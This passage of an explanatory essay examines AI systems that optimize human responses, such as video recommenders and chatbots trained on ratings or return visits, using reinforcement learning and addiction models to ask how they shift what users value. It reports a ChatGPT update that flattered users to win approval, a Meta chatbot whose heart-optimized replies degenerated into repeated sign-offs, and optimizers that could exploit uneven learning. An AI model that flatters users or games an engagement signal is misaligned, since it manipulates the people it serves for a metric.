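# AI systems that optimize human responses as trainers of human values

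## The person, the optimizer and the loop between them

Many AI systems learn from how people respond to them. Video apps choose the next clip based on what viewers with similar histories watched to the end. Chatbot companies train their models on thumbs-up ratings, or keep whichever version brings more users back the next day. Users also learn what to expect from an app, and open it more or less often as a result. Because each side adapts to the other, a person may want different things after a year of using such a system, and the system may have caused part of the change.

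Computational psychiatry, which builds mathematical models of mental disorders, has worked out how rewards set a person's values and how addictive drugs distort them. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, has studied systems that change the preferences they serve. The two fields use different vocabularies, so this section defines a few terms. The *optimizer* is the AI system together with the process that trains or selects it to raise some measured human response. The *response signal* is that measurement, such as a click, viewing time, a thumbs-up or a return visit. A *preference shift* is a change in what a person wants or chooses that results from interacting with a system.

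### One turn of the loop

The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail the recommender that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, tested on apps with 400 million daily users. The model takes a user's viewing history and generates the next clip. The user watches some of it and swipes on. The system then ranks the viewing time as a percentile among that user's times for earlier clips of similar length. Clips in the top quarter of a training batch count as +1, clips the user marked "dislike" count as −1, and the rest are not used. Training makes the +1 clips more probable for users with similar histories, and the adjusted model generates the next clip.

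In live tests against its predecessor, the new system raised the time people spent in the main app by 0.467% and in a lighter version by 0.741%. How much each measure rises depends on what the engineers reward. When they used playing time as the signal, comments on the main app went up by 0.9%. When they used a score that blended several goals, comments went up by 15.5%, and time in the app rose slightly less than under the playing-time signal.

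Each turn of the loop also changes the viewer, but Kuaishou's logs don't record that change separately. A clip that is funnier than expected makes opening the app slightly more attractive the next time the viewer has ten minutes to kill, and a dull one makes it slightly less attractive. The effect of one clip is small, but people watch so many that the effects can add up.

### Two learners, two updates

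The person and the optimizer both learn by reinforcement learning. A learner tries an action, receives a number that indicates how well it went, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher numbers. Nobody shows it the right answer. Psychologists use reinforcement learning to model animals and people, and computer scientists use it to train machines.

For the person, the simplest standard model is the one that Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain with a gambler at two slot machines. The gambler does not know how often each machine pays and has to find out by playing. For every action *a* the model stores a number *Q(a)*, the reward the person has come to expect from it. After each experience the number moves:

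$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

Here *r* is the reward the person actually received, and the bracket is the *reward prediction error*, the gap between what came and what the person expected. The learning rate *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap one experience closes. Choice then follows a rule called softmax:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions. The person chooses actions with higher *Q* more often. When *β* is zero, the person picks at random, and as *β* grows, the person becomes more likely to pick the action with the highest *Q*, until they do so almost every time.

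An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a woman expects a value of 0.2 from a video feed and 0.3 from a book, with *α* at 0.1 and *β* at 5. She picks the feed 38% of the time. If an evening with the feed is worth 1, her *Q* for it rises to 0.28 and she picks it 47% of the time. After ten such evenings, with the book as good as before, her *Q* for the feed is 0.72 and she picks it 89% of the time.

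The model is one hypothesis about behavior, and there are competing ones. Wilson and Collins also describe a "choice kernel", which tracks only how often a person has recently taken an action, not whether the action was rewarded. Either model could fit someone who opens an app every night, and a well-designed experiment is needed to distinguish between the two.

The optimizer's update looks different on the page:

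$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

*θ* stands for the system's parameters, often billions of numbers, and *J(θ)* for the expected total response signal with those parameters. The gradient ∇*J* is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises that total fastest, and *η* is the step size. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rule for any cumulative reward.

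*Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete example of *J* by modeling a music feed as a chain of decisions. The situation at each step is the listener's history so far, and the action is the next track. The response signal is 1 for a "like" plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the listener played, so a like counts ten times as much as a full listen. Later signals are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a like ten tracks ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The training method, REINFORCE, raises or lowers the probability of each recommended track according to the signals that followed it.

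A recommendation changes the situations the system later encounters, partly by changing the listener. That effect isn't known beforehand, but such methods don't need a model of how people change, because the policy gradient theorem lets them estimate the direction of improvement from recorded sequences of situations, actions and signals. If a run of tracks makes listeners more likely to press "like" a few tracks later, the update favors that run, whatever the reason. Matveev and colleagues trained on logged sessions, so no real listener reacted to their new model, but listeners do react to a deployed feed.

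The two equations also use different quantities. The person learns from *r*, which the optimizer never observes, and the optimizer learns from the response signal, which is something the person does. Each quantity depends on the other learner, because the optimizer's parameters determine what the person sees and hence *r*, while the person's *Q* determines what they choose and hence the signal.

### How fast the machine side learns

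In the model, people update after every experience. The machine side changes at several speeds, and its fastest changes do not alter its parameters.

Within a session, only the model's input changes. The music feed records each track and the listener's reaction in its history, so skipping a ballad can change the next pick immediately. A chatbot's input similarly includes the conversation so far, so if a user bristles at criticism, the next reply may well be gentler.

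A stored record, such as a feed's watch history or a chatbot's memory, carries the adaptation from one session to the next. Chatbot memory saves material from earlier conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, notes that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

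Retraining changes the parameters themselves, at intervals ranging from minutes to months. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that sends newly trained parameters to the live service every few minutes. A YouTube system covered in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) trains continuously on data less than a day old. Language models used to be updated much less often. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year. The gap has since narrowed, and the coding company Cursor now uses its users' reactions to train a new version of its model as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues).

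Companies can also select among finished versions without using gradients. In an A/B test, random groups of users get different versions and the company compares the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI tested a handful of GPT-4o candidates this way in April 2025. One of them, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI released it despite doubts from the team responsible for the chatbot's tone, then withdrew it within days. Such selection can favor an effect on users even if nobody intends it, as long as the versions differ in that effect and the effect improves the metric.

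Selection can also detect changes in people that retraining misses. The YouTube system credits a recommendation with what happens over the following 4 to 10 hours, so its training doesn't account for a taste that takes three months to form. A test that counts returning users over several weeks is more likely to detect slow changes. Short-term signals can also stand in for long-term ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a chatbot on the heart emoji that users can attach to its messages. They chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week.

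When a conversation with a fixed-weight chatbot ends and the memory feature is off, the model retains nothing of it, while the user keeps whatever they learned. The user's responses can change how the chatbot behaves in later conversations only through memory or the next release. Developers train that release on ratings pooled from all users, who have already spent months getting used to the current version.

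### Four things called value

So far, "value" has meant only the stored expectation *Q*. People ordinarily use the word for at least three other things, and these can diverge within a single evening.

For example, a nurse gets home from a late shift. On a scale from 0 to 1, months of good evenings have taught her to expect about 0.6 from her video app, which is its *learned value*. Her phone buzzes with a notification and, although she is tired, she feels a pull of 0.9, well above the enjoyment she would predict if asked. That pull is *wanting*, which neuroscientists call incentive salience, and it can grow without any increase in pleasure. The clips turn out to be stale, and her enjoyment of them, or *liking*, is 0.2. On a free morning she would say that she wants those evenings for sleep and wishes the notifications didn't tempt her. Her *endorsed value* for the late-night session, what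 she wants on reflection to want, is close to zero.

The app's log records that she responded promptly to a notification and watched for perhaps forty minutes. The optimizer cannot determine from that record alone which of the four produced the session. If *r* in her update measures liking, one dull evening lowers her learned value from 0.6 to 0.56, and she will probably return the next day.

Buttons that seem to measure liking directly also have problems. Users gave a heart to about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages, often to end a conversation warmly. When Han and colleagues optimized the model too strongly for hearts, it began repeating sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

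Endorsed value appears in neither equation. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call such preferences meta-preferences and cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's observation that people can disown some of their own desires. They do not assume that calm, reflective judgment is always right, since some people feel that their true preferences come out in the emotional parts of life. The nurse's opinion on a free morning is evidence of what she values, but it may not be conclusive.

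### A person with fixed preferences, or one who learns

Much of alignment research starts from a simpler model of a person, in which preferences already exist and the machine only has to learn them. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed". Inverse reinforcement learning turns this idea into an algorithm that takes a record of behavior and estimates the reward function that would lead a rational or "noisily rational" person to behave that way. The noisy version commonly uses the softmax rule given above, but with *Q* fixed.

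The woman with the book went from choosing the feed 38% of the time to choosing it 89% of the time. An algorithm that assumes constant preferences will fit one set of values to her whole record and count the later evenings as evidence of what she preferred all along. Inferring preferences from choices is uncertain even for a person who never changes. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behavior cannot reveal both what people prefer and how rational they are unless the observer adds assumptions about what people ought to do.

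The fixed-preference assumption is more wrong for some preferences than for others. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences shift with age, hunger, the wording of a question and the act of choosing. But choosing mostly changes preferences that were already weak or uncertain, and broad values such as security or benevolence are fairly persistent. An assistant that books a flight loses little by treating its user's tastes as settled. The assumption looks much worse for a new app, because users arrive without firm preferences and form them mostly from using the product.

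Recommender engineers have never really assumed that preferences are fixed. Liu and colleagues built Monolith because a user's interests can change from one minute to the next, and they treat this as "concept drift" that the system must track. Drift in that sense comes from outside the system. Modeling the possibility that the system's own output changes the user's interests requires a different formalism. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) provides one, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the AI's actions can alter the person's reward function.

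According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users got what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, on the grounds that returning shows the product is useful. That inference is fair for a person with fixed preferences, but a person who learns might also return because past sessions raised an expectation that later ones no longer meet, or because a cue has become attractive in itself.

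Two questions matter for any such system: what the person comes to value through using it, and whether that change raises the response signal the optimizer receives. The answer to one does not settle the other. A listener who learns to love jazz from a music feed has changed, probably for the better, and may give the feed more likes as a result. Another listener may tire of the feed and leave, which is also a preference shift, but one that lowers the signal. The troubling case is a change that raises the signal but that the person would not endorse on reflection.

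## How prediction errors set values, and how drugs distort them

The rule that moved the woman from her book to her video feed applies only when a reward arrives. It assigns no value to the buzz of the phone beforehand, although people plainly learn to care about such signals. Temporal-difference learning, a machine-learning algorithm whose inventors drew on animal experiments, also assigns value to these earlier signals. Addiction researchers have built on it because it describes how ordinary rewards set values and lets them add the effect of a drug. Whether an app could have the same effect without a drug depends largely on one term in their equation.

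### From the reward to the cue

Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, give the standard form of the algorithm:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here *s* is the situation a person is in, *s′* is the next one, and *V(s)* is the reward the person has learned to expect from *s* onward. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The *temporal-difference error* *δ* is positive when the reward just received and the discounted rewards now expected add up to more than the person had expected. A message that good news is on its way can therefore produce a positive error before the news arrives.

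Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times, a drop of juice worth 1 follows two seconds later, *α* is 0.1, and there is no discounting. The light starts with a value of 0, so on the first trial the juice produces an error of 1, which raises the light's value to 0.1. After 10 trials the light's value is 0.65. The light now produces an error of 0.65 when it comes on, because the expected reward has just risen by that much, and the juice produces an error of only 0.35. After 50 trials nearly all of the error occurs when the light comes on, and the juice barely changes the light's value. If the juice then fails to come, the error when it was due is about −1.

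In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz found much the same pattern in monkeys' brains when he recorded from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. The neurons fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. Once a cue reliably predicted the juice, they fired in response to the cue instead of the juice, and they paused when expected juice didn't arrive. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague linked these bursts to the temporal-difference error. Seriès's university lecture *Examples of Reinforcement Learning Models applied to Computational Psychiatry* quotes a description of that link as the "largest success of computational neuroscience".

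Dopamine firing does not match prediction errors exactly. Liebenow and colleagues note that dopamine neurons fire only about four times a second at rest, so their firing can only fall slightly and conveys little about how bad a disappointment was.

### A surge that learning cannot cancel

Cocaine raises dopamine by a chemical route, whether or not the user expected the dose. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, built a model of addiction on that fact. If dopamine bursts are the brain's error signal, he reasoned, the drug produces a "better than expected" signal every time, and no amount of learning can make it go away. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, therefore replaced the ordinary error with this one:

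$$\delta = \max\{\gamma^{d}\,[R(s') + V(s')] - V(s) + D(s'),\; D(s')\}$$

*R* is the part of the drug's effect that behaves like any other reward, *D* is the dopamine surge, and *d* is the time the user spends in situation *s* before the drug arrives. The second entry in the braces keeps the error from falling below *D*. Each dose therefore raises the learned value by at least *αD*, as Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*. Without that entry, the learned value would stop rising at *R* + *D*, and *D* would just be extra reward.

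With *α* at 0.1, *R* at 1 and *D* at 0.5, each dose raises the drug's value by at least 0.05. The value passes 1 on the eleventh dose and then keeps rising by 0.05 a dose, whereas an ordinary reward of 1 could never raise it above 1.

Redish used much lower settings, a *D* of 0.025 and a learning rate of 0.05, so each dose raised the value by at least about 0.001, and it could take some 800 doses to add 1. His simulated agents chose repeatedly between a lever that delivered food and a lever that delivered the drug. At first they treated the drug much like any other reward, but with experience they came to take it even when the food was worth more. Food could still compete with the drug, but the more drug an agent had taken, the more food was needed. Redish saw a parallel in treatment programs that give cocaine users vouchers for staying off the drug, which help but don't always work. His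 model implies that vouchers should work best early in drug use.

Redish's model also differs from the older economic theory of rational addiction, in which a user weighs the short-term pain of quitting against its long-term benefits, discounts the benefits, and rationally keeps using. Redish argues that under this theory, a user should respond to the price of a drug about as much as to the price of anything else. In his simulations, however, demand for natural rewards fell almost twice as steeply with cost as demand for the drug, and the gap should widen with use.

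One physiological prediction of Redish's model is that, after training, an ordinary reward produces dopamine only at the cue, whereas cocaine produces it at the cue and again when the drug arrives. In support, Redish cites an experiment by Phillips and colleagues that found both signals in rats that had learned to associate a light and sound with cocaine.

### Where the drug model fails

A different prediction of Redish's model failed. If a rat learns that a light predicts food, and then gets the light and a new sound together before the same food, it learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. It happens because the light already predicts the food, which leaves no error for the rat to learn from. In the model, cocaine always leaves an error, so the sound should gain value and blocking should not occur. Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007, and Dezfouli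 and colleagues report that blocking did occur with cocaine. This result counts against a central part of the model, because the prediction follows from the floor under the error, however small *D* is.

Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit, because the body compensates for drugs. When he tried a version of the model in which each dose makes dopamine 1% less effective, values stayed finite. With the numbers used above, the floor could then add only about 5 to the drug's value, no matter how many doses followed. This change doesn't restore blocking, though, because the weakened dopamine surge still produces a positive prediction error.

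Dezfouli and colleagues made a larger change. In their model the brain measures every reward against a baseline, which they subtract from the error:

$$\delta = \max\{r + V(s') - Q(s,a) + D,\; D\} - (\bar{R} + \kappa)$$

*R̄* is a running average of recent rewards. *κ* is an abnormal addition that rises gradually with each dose of the drug and declines slowly with ordinary rewards. Once the baseline rises to *D*, the error can reach zero, so learning can stop and blocking returns. In the simulation, the drug's value climbs, levels off and eventually falls somewhat. The higher baseline also makes other rewards less effective, which is consistent with evidence that cocaine users respond less to money. Redish's original model could not produce that effect because the drug did not change decisions about anything else.

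Other critics object to the whole idea that drugs "hijack" the brain's valuation of rewards. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* (Manu, 2025) cites evidence that mice lacking dopamine still develop a preference for cocaine. Rats given a choice between a drug and another rat's company consistently chose company, even after long use and across several drugs and doses. When researchers increased the cocaine in each dose, rats waited longer between doses, although a simple reward model predicts they would work faster for a bigger reward. Many people also recover without treatment. Manu concludes that addiction is a biased form of choice that depends on a person's circumstances, including stress and the lack of other sources of meaning.

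Redish had already allowed for some of these points. He wrote that dopamine is unlikely to be the only reason drugs are addictive, and he listed how animals regulate their drug levels among the things his model leaves out. The rats' preference for company is harder to reconcile with his equation. If the value of a drug kept rising with every dose, the rats that had taken the most doses should be the least willing to give it up for a companion.

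### The dispute over dopamine

Redish's *D* also assumes that dopamine carries the prediction error, which neuroscientists have debated since 2022. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that when something important happens, an animal learns by searching its memory for what came before, and that dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. They call their model ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations).

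They ran eleven tests on mice in situations where the two theories make different predictions. In one, mice with no laboratory experience received drops of sugar water at random intervals averaging 12 seconds. If dopamine signals surprise, the dopamine response should be strongest at first and shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar there. Instead, it grew in every mouse. In another test, the researchers stopped rewarding a cue. The mice soon stopped licking in anticipation, but the cue kept triggering dopamine long afterward.

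The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay by a scientist who defends prediction errors, argues that these tests ruled out only simple versions of temporal-difference learning. The writer's group had put mice in a virtual corridor and teleported them closer to a reward or farther away. Dopamine jumped up or down with each move, as it should if it tracks changes in expected reward. According to the essay, the new model doesn't reproduce that result.

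Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, gave mice extra rewards between the usual pairings of a cue with a reward. The extra rewards weakened the response to the cue unless another cue announced them. Temporal-difference learning can explain this if the model suitably represents the time between trials, but Qian and colleagues argue that ANCCR cannot. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* answers that the mice may have treated the two cues as interchangeable, in which case ANCCR predicts the same result. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports on further mouse experiments, in which researchers replaced water rewards with direct stimulation of dopamine fibers. The results support prediction errors. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025),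 in *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance*, take neither side and argue that dopamine may govern how animals perform an action rather than what they learn.

This dispute matters more for drugs than for apps, because Redish's *D* is a claim about what dopamine does. The rule for ordinary rewards can still describe behavior, whatever the neurons turn out to signal. Jeong and colleagues also reproduce blocking with their model.

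One finding from the ANCCR side does bear on apps. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* compared mice that received rewards close together with mice that received them far apart. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, what the mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards, so both groups needed the same total time to learn. If people learn this way too, a viewer may learn no more about the feed from a hundred clips in an hour than from ten spread over the same hour. A model with a fixed learning rate per clip would then overstate the effect of the number of clips.

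### A screen has no drug term

A video app has no equivalent of *D*, because pictures and sounds reach the brain through the senses and people can learn to expect whatever reward they bring. An optimizer could hold a viewer's prediction error at 0.5 only by delivering a bigger reward each time, since each error of 0.5 raises the viewer's expectation by 0.05. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, with *α* at 0.1.

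| Exposures so far | Learned value, ordinary reward of 1 | Learned value, drug with *R* = 1 and *D* = 0.5 | Ordinary reward needed next for an error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 5.48 | 5.5 |

The reward would have to grow elevenfold over 100 exposures and keep growing after that. Real improvements are much smaller. Kuaishou's new recommender raised viewing time by less than 1% over its predecessor. Viewing time is not the same as reward, but it is hard to imagine a feed becoming eleven times as enjoyable in a few weeks.

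In the model, however, users come back according to the learned value, so a company can keep them without a constant prediction error. If the woman's feed has settled at a value of 1 and her book at 0.3, with *β* still at 5, she picks the feed on 97% of evenings even though it no longer surprises her.

The feed differs from Redish's drug when the alternative improves. If she finds a book that is also worth 1, she reads on half of her evenings. If the alternative to the book were a drug with a value of 5.48, she would choose the book less than once in a billion choices. With a drug term in the model, better alternatives would hardly reduce her use of the feed. The rats' preference for company suggests that even real drugs aren't that resistant to alternatives.

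An ordinary reward can still lead a learner astray if it comes immediately and its harm comes later. In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) trained agents to play Snake, a game in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" based on Redish's model, but it is just a larger reward that also makes the snake grow by several squares at once. Unlike Redish's model, it has no term that learning cannot cancel. The agents scored worse with the drug available and ate slightly more of it than of the normal food, though the difference was not significant.

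The experiment is weak evidence of addiction. By the paper's formula, the drug's reward would have to be more than 55 times that of food to guarantee addictive behavior, and the reward from the strongest drug tested was six times that of food. Behzadan and colleagues suspect that the agents had settled on a mediocre strategy and that more exploration during training could have fixed this.

### Novelty, personalization and uncertain rewards

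Even if a screen has no *D*, novelty might keep the errors coming, because nobody can have learned the value of something they have never seen. Suppose an app adds a new game, and each play is worth 1. The errors run 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and their average stays above 0.5 for the first 16 plays. If the app replaced the game every 16 plays with an entirely unfamiliar one, it could keep the average error above 0.5 without raising the reward.

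But the value of each game still cannot exceed 1. Users also learn about the app itself. Once they expect something new whenever they open it, the app's value already includes the pleasure of novelty, so another new game is no longer better than expected.

Personalization raises the reward itself. If better recommendations raise a viewer's average reward per clip from 0.6 to 0.9, she gets a run of positive prediction errors, which fade as her learned value rises to 0.9. She is now more motivated to open the app, which may be entirely sensible, since the clips are better. Further positive errors require further improvements, which presumably become harder to find.

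In the model of Dezfouli and colleagues, the baseline *R̄* averages all recent rewards, which suggests that a steady supply of good clips also raises the standard against which a person measures everything else. Any plentiful reward has this effect in the model, although the abnormal addition *κ* grows only with the drug.

Uncertain rewards can produce a more lasting distortion. Suppose half of the clips in a feed are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. A viewer with a single learning rate ends up with a value that hovers around 0.5, which is correct. Now suppose that she learns faster from pleasant surprises, at a rate *α₊* of 0.2, than from disappointments, at a rate *α₋* of 0.1. If *p* is the chance of a good clip, her value settles on average where the upward and downward pushes balance:

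$$p\,\alpha_{+}(1 - V) = (1-p)\,\alpha_{-}V \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{p\,\alpha_{+}}{p\,\alpha_{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha_{-}}$$

With these numbers, *V* is 0.67. She would pick this feed over a pastime that reliably gives her 0.6 about 58% of the time, even though the feed gives her less on average. The clips fall short of her estimate by an average of 0.17, but the estimate doesn't come down, because each disappointment lowers it only half as much as a pleasant surprise of the same size raises it.

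An optimizer would still do better by making every clip good, which would raise the value to 1. The distortion helps the optimizer when good clips are scarce. Suppose a service can deliver an average reward of only 0.5. This viewer values the feed at 0.5 if every clip is worth 0.5, but at 0.67 if the service randomly mixes excellent clips with worthless ones. An optimizer that learns from return visits could end up using the random mix. The value can never exceed that of the best clip, so the effect has a limit, unlike that of Redish's drug.

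Physiology gives some reason to think that people learn faster from good news than from bad. Redish notes that dopamine activity drops much less after a missing reward than it rises after an unexpected one. Liebenow and colleagues cite evidence that learning from positive and from negative outcomes may depend on different genes, and describe separate groups of dopamine neurons that respond to rewards and to punishments. These findings don't establish the two-to-one ratio in the example, and a small pause in firing could still have a large effect on learning if other parts of the brain are sensitive to it.

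In *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, Lak, Stauffer and Schultz found that monkeys' dopamine neurons came to respond to a cue according to how often reward had followed it. This supports the idea that animals learn the value of uncertain rewards from experience, but it does not show whether they overestimate that value.

Swapping the two learning rates makes the viewer learn more from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. She then values the same feed at 0.33, well below what it is worth, and unpredictable rewards would drive her away. An optimizer that personalizes its service might give irregular rewards to people who learn more from pleasant surprises and steady rewards to people who learn more from disappointments, because each group comes back more often that way. Field data are needed to show whether likes and comments affect real users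 like this.

### Ten ways a decision can go wrong

The drug term was only one hypothesis about addiction, and Redish had moved to a broader view by 2008. In *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process*, Redish, Jensen and Johnson (2008) reply to critics of their earlier article, which described addiction as a malfunction of the brain's decision-making machinery. The earlier article divides that machinery into a system that plans by imagining outcomes, one that repeats learned habits, and one that recognizes what kind of situation the person is in. It lists ten weak points in the machinery. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, writes that the definition of addiction is still elusive.

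| Vulnerability | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Departure from the body's normal balance | The person needs the drug to relieve a physical deficit. |
| Changed set point | The body adjusts to the drug and treats its presence as normal. |
| False reward signals | A substance triggers the brain's pleasure signals directly. |
| Overvaluation in planning | The person imagines an outcome as better than it will be. |
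| Faulty search | The person keeps thinking of the same option and overlooks others. |
| Misclassified situations | The person applies what they learned in one situation to another that only looks similar. |
| Overvaluation in habit | The stored value of an action grows too large, as with Redish's *D*. |
| Imbalance between planning and habit | Habit takes over decisions that call for thought, or the reverse. |
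| Overly steep discounting | The person gives too little weight to later consequences. |
| Changed learning rates | The person learns too much or too little from some outcomes. |

A drug can chemically alter the body's balance, its set points and its pleasure signals, and it is hard to see how a video feed could do so in the same way. Most of the other failures don't require a chemical. A viewer who remembers last month's best evening when deciding whether to open the app overvalues the app in planning. A gambler who treats each loss as a special case and each win as typical has misclassified the situation and keeps an inflated estimate of the game's value. The viewer with unequal learning rates falls under the last row of the table.

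Redish and colleagues expected the weak points to differ between drugs, behaviors and people, and so to call for different treatments. The same would be true of apps. Turning off notifications might help someone who opens an app out of habit, which can persist after the rewards have lost their appeal, or someone who has become sensitized to its cues. It would do much less for someone who plans an evening around the app because they expect too much from it. That person might benefit more from recording how much they enjoyed each session.

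## Wanting without liking, and habit

Prediction errors explain how people learn what to expect from an app, but not why the nurse in the earlier example felt a pull of 0.9 toward an app from which she expected only 0.6. Two theories from addiction research might explain the gap. In one, repeated exposure makes a cue more attractive without making the reward more pleasant. In the other, repetition turns an action into a habit that no longer depends on its outcome. Either process can raise clicks and return visits, which many optimizers learn from.

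### Dopamine without pleasure

In the 1980s most researchers believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, tested the idea by watching rats' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human infants do. If dopamine produced pleasure, rats without it should lick less. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reports that rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in key reward areas never ate or drank of their own accord, but licked their lips as usual when sugar water flowed into their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat more, but they showed no sign of enjoying the food more.

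Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting rather than liking. Terry Robinson, a colleague at Michigan, was studying sensitization, in which a drug's effect grows with repeated use, the reverse of tolerance. In 1993 they combined the two ideas in the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction. They proposed that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly to the drug and to its cues. Wanting then grows, while liking may stay the same or fall. Sensitization can last for years after a person quits, so the theory also explains why people relapse long after withdrawal ends.

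A sensitized person wants the drug in bursts, mostly when a cue appears in a familiar setting, and stress or excitement makes the wanting stronger. Flight attendants who smoke, for instance, typically don't crave a cigarette until a long flight is nearly over. People may not notice the wanting. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for a placebo. They said both buttons were worthless, and often insisted that they had tried both equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

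Most people who try a drug never reach this state. About 25 to 40% of those who try heroin become addicted, and fewer than 4% of patients who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Susceptibility to sensitization varies with genes, sex, hormones, earlier stress or trauma, and the setting in which a person takes the drug. Timing also matters, since rats that take cocaine in binges separated by pauses become more sensitized than rats with unbroken access for six hours or more. Many people who abuse drugs when young stop on their own by their thirties or forties, and Robinson and Berridge suspect that many of them never became strongly sensitized.

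### Objections and replies

Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction requires only that wanting grow more than liking. Some critics point out that people with addictions often enjoy their drugs as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge agree, and they accept some blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

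A more basic objection is that wanting and liking have a common source. In Rolls's theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, genes or learning specify something as a reward once, and this explains both the effort an animal makes to get the reward and its emotional response on receiving it. This may hold for most rewards most of the time, but Berridge's rats enjoyed sugar and never went to get it, so liking can occur without wanting. Rolls also accepts that learned cues can drive approach through dopamine and contribute to addiction, which narrows the disagreement.

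Researchers also disagree about how much cues matter. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, notes that people who react more strongly to drug cues are not reliably more dependent. Robinson and Berridge cite a meta-analysis in which each one-unit increase in cue and craving measures was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use and relapse. Both findings could be right, since cues might influence when a person uses a drug without determining how dependent they are.

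Other critics say that addiction is a choice like any other, since people with addictions can sometimes resist and respond to incentives. Robinson and Berridge accept those facts but compare addiction to starvation. A starving person can turn down food many times, but few could do so every time, and a recovering addict may relapse after failing to resist just once.

### Sensitization without a drug

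Robinson and Berridge developed their theory to explain drug addiction, so it applies to apps only if people can become sensitized without taking a drug. They now think that some people do, through gambling, binge eating or pornography. Brain scans show that people with these problems react more strongly to related cues than other people do, but the scans don't show whether the strong reaction or the problem came first.

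Treatment for Parkinson's disease provides more direct evidence that dopamine can create new wants. Up to 45% of patients who take drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, and some begin to gamble, shop or use the internet compulsively. Some also crave the medication itself, without necessarily liking it more than other patients do. All of these cases, though, involve a drug that acts on dopamine.

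The best evidence that rewards alone can have such an effect comes from uncertain rewards. Rats find a cue that brings food half the time more attractive than one that always brings food. Prediction errors cannot explain this. If the food is worth 1, the uncertain cue has a learned value of only 0.5, so something else must more than double its pull. Learning faster from pleasant surprises could raise the uncertain cue's value, but never above 1. Rats with a history of uncertain food rewards also react more strongly to amphetamine, which is a standard sign of sensitization.

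It is not known whether uncertainty does the same to people who scroll through a feed. *Craving money?*, which models how gambling cues trigger craving, assumes that craving increases with both the size of a win and its probability. In that model, a guaranteed win would trigger more craving than an uncertain win of the same size, contrary to what the rats did.

### A gain on learned value

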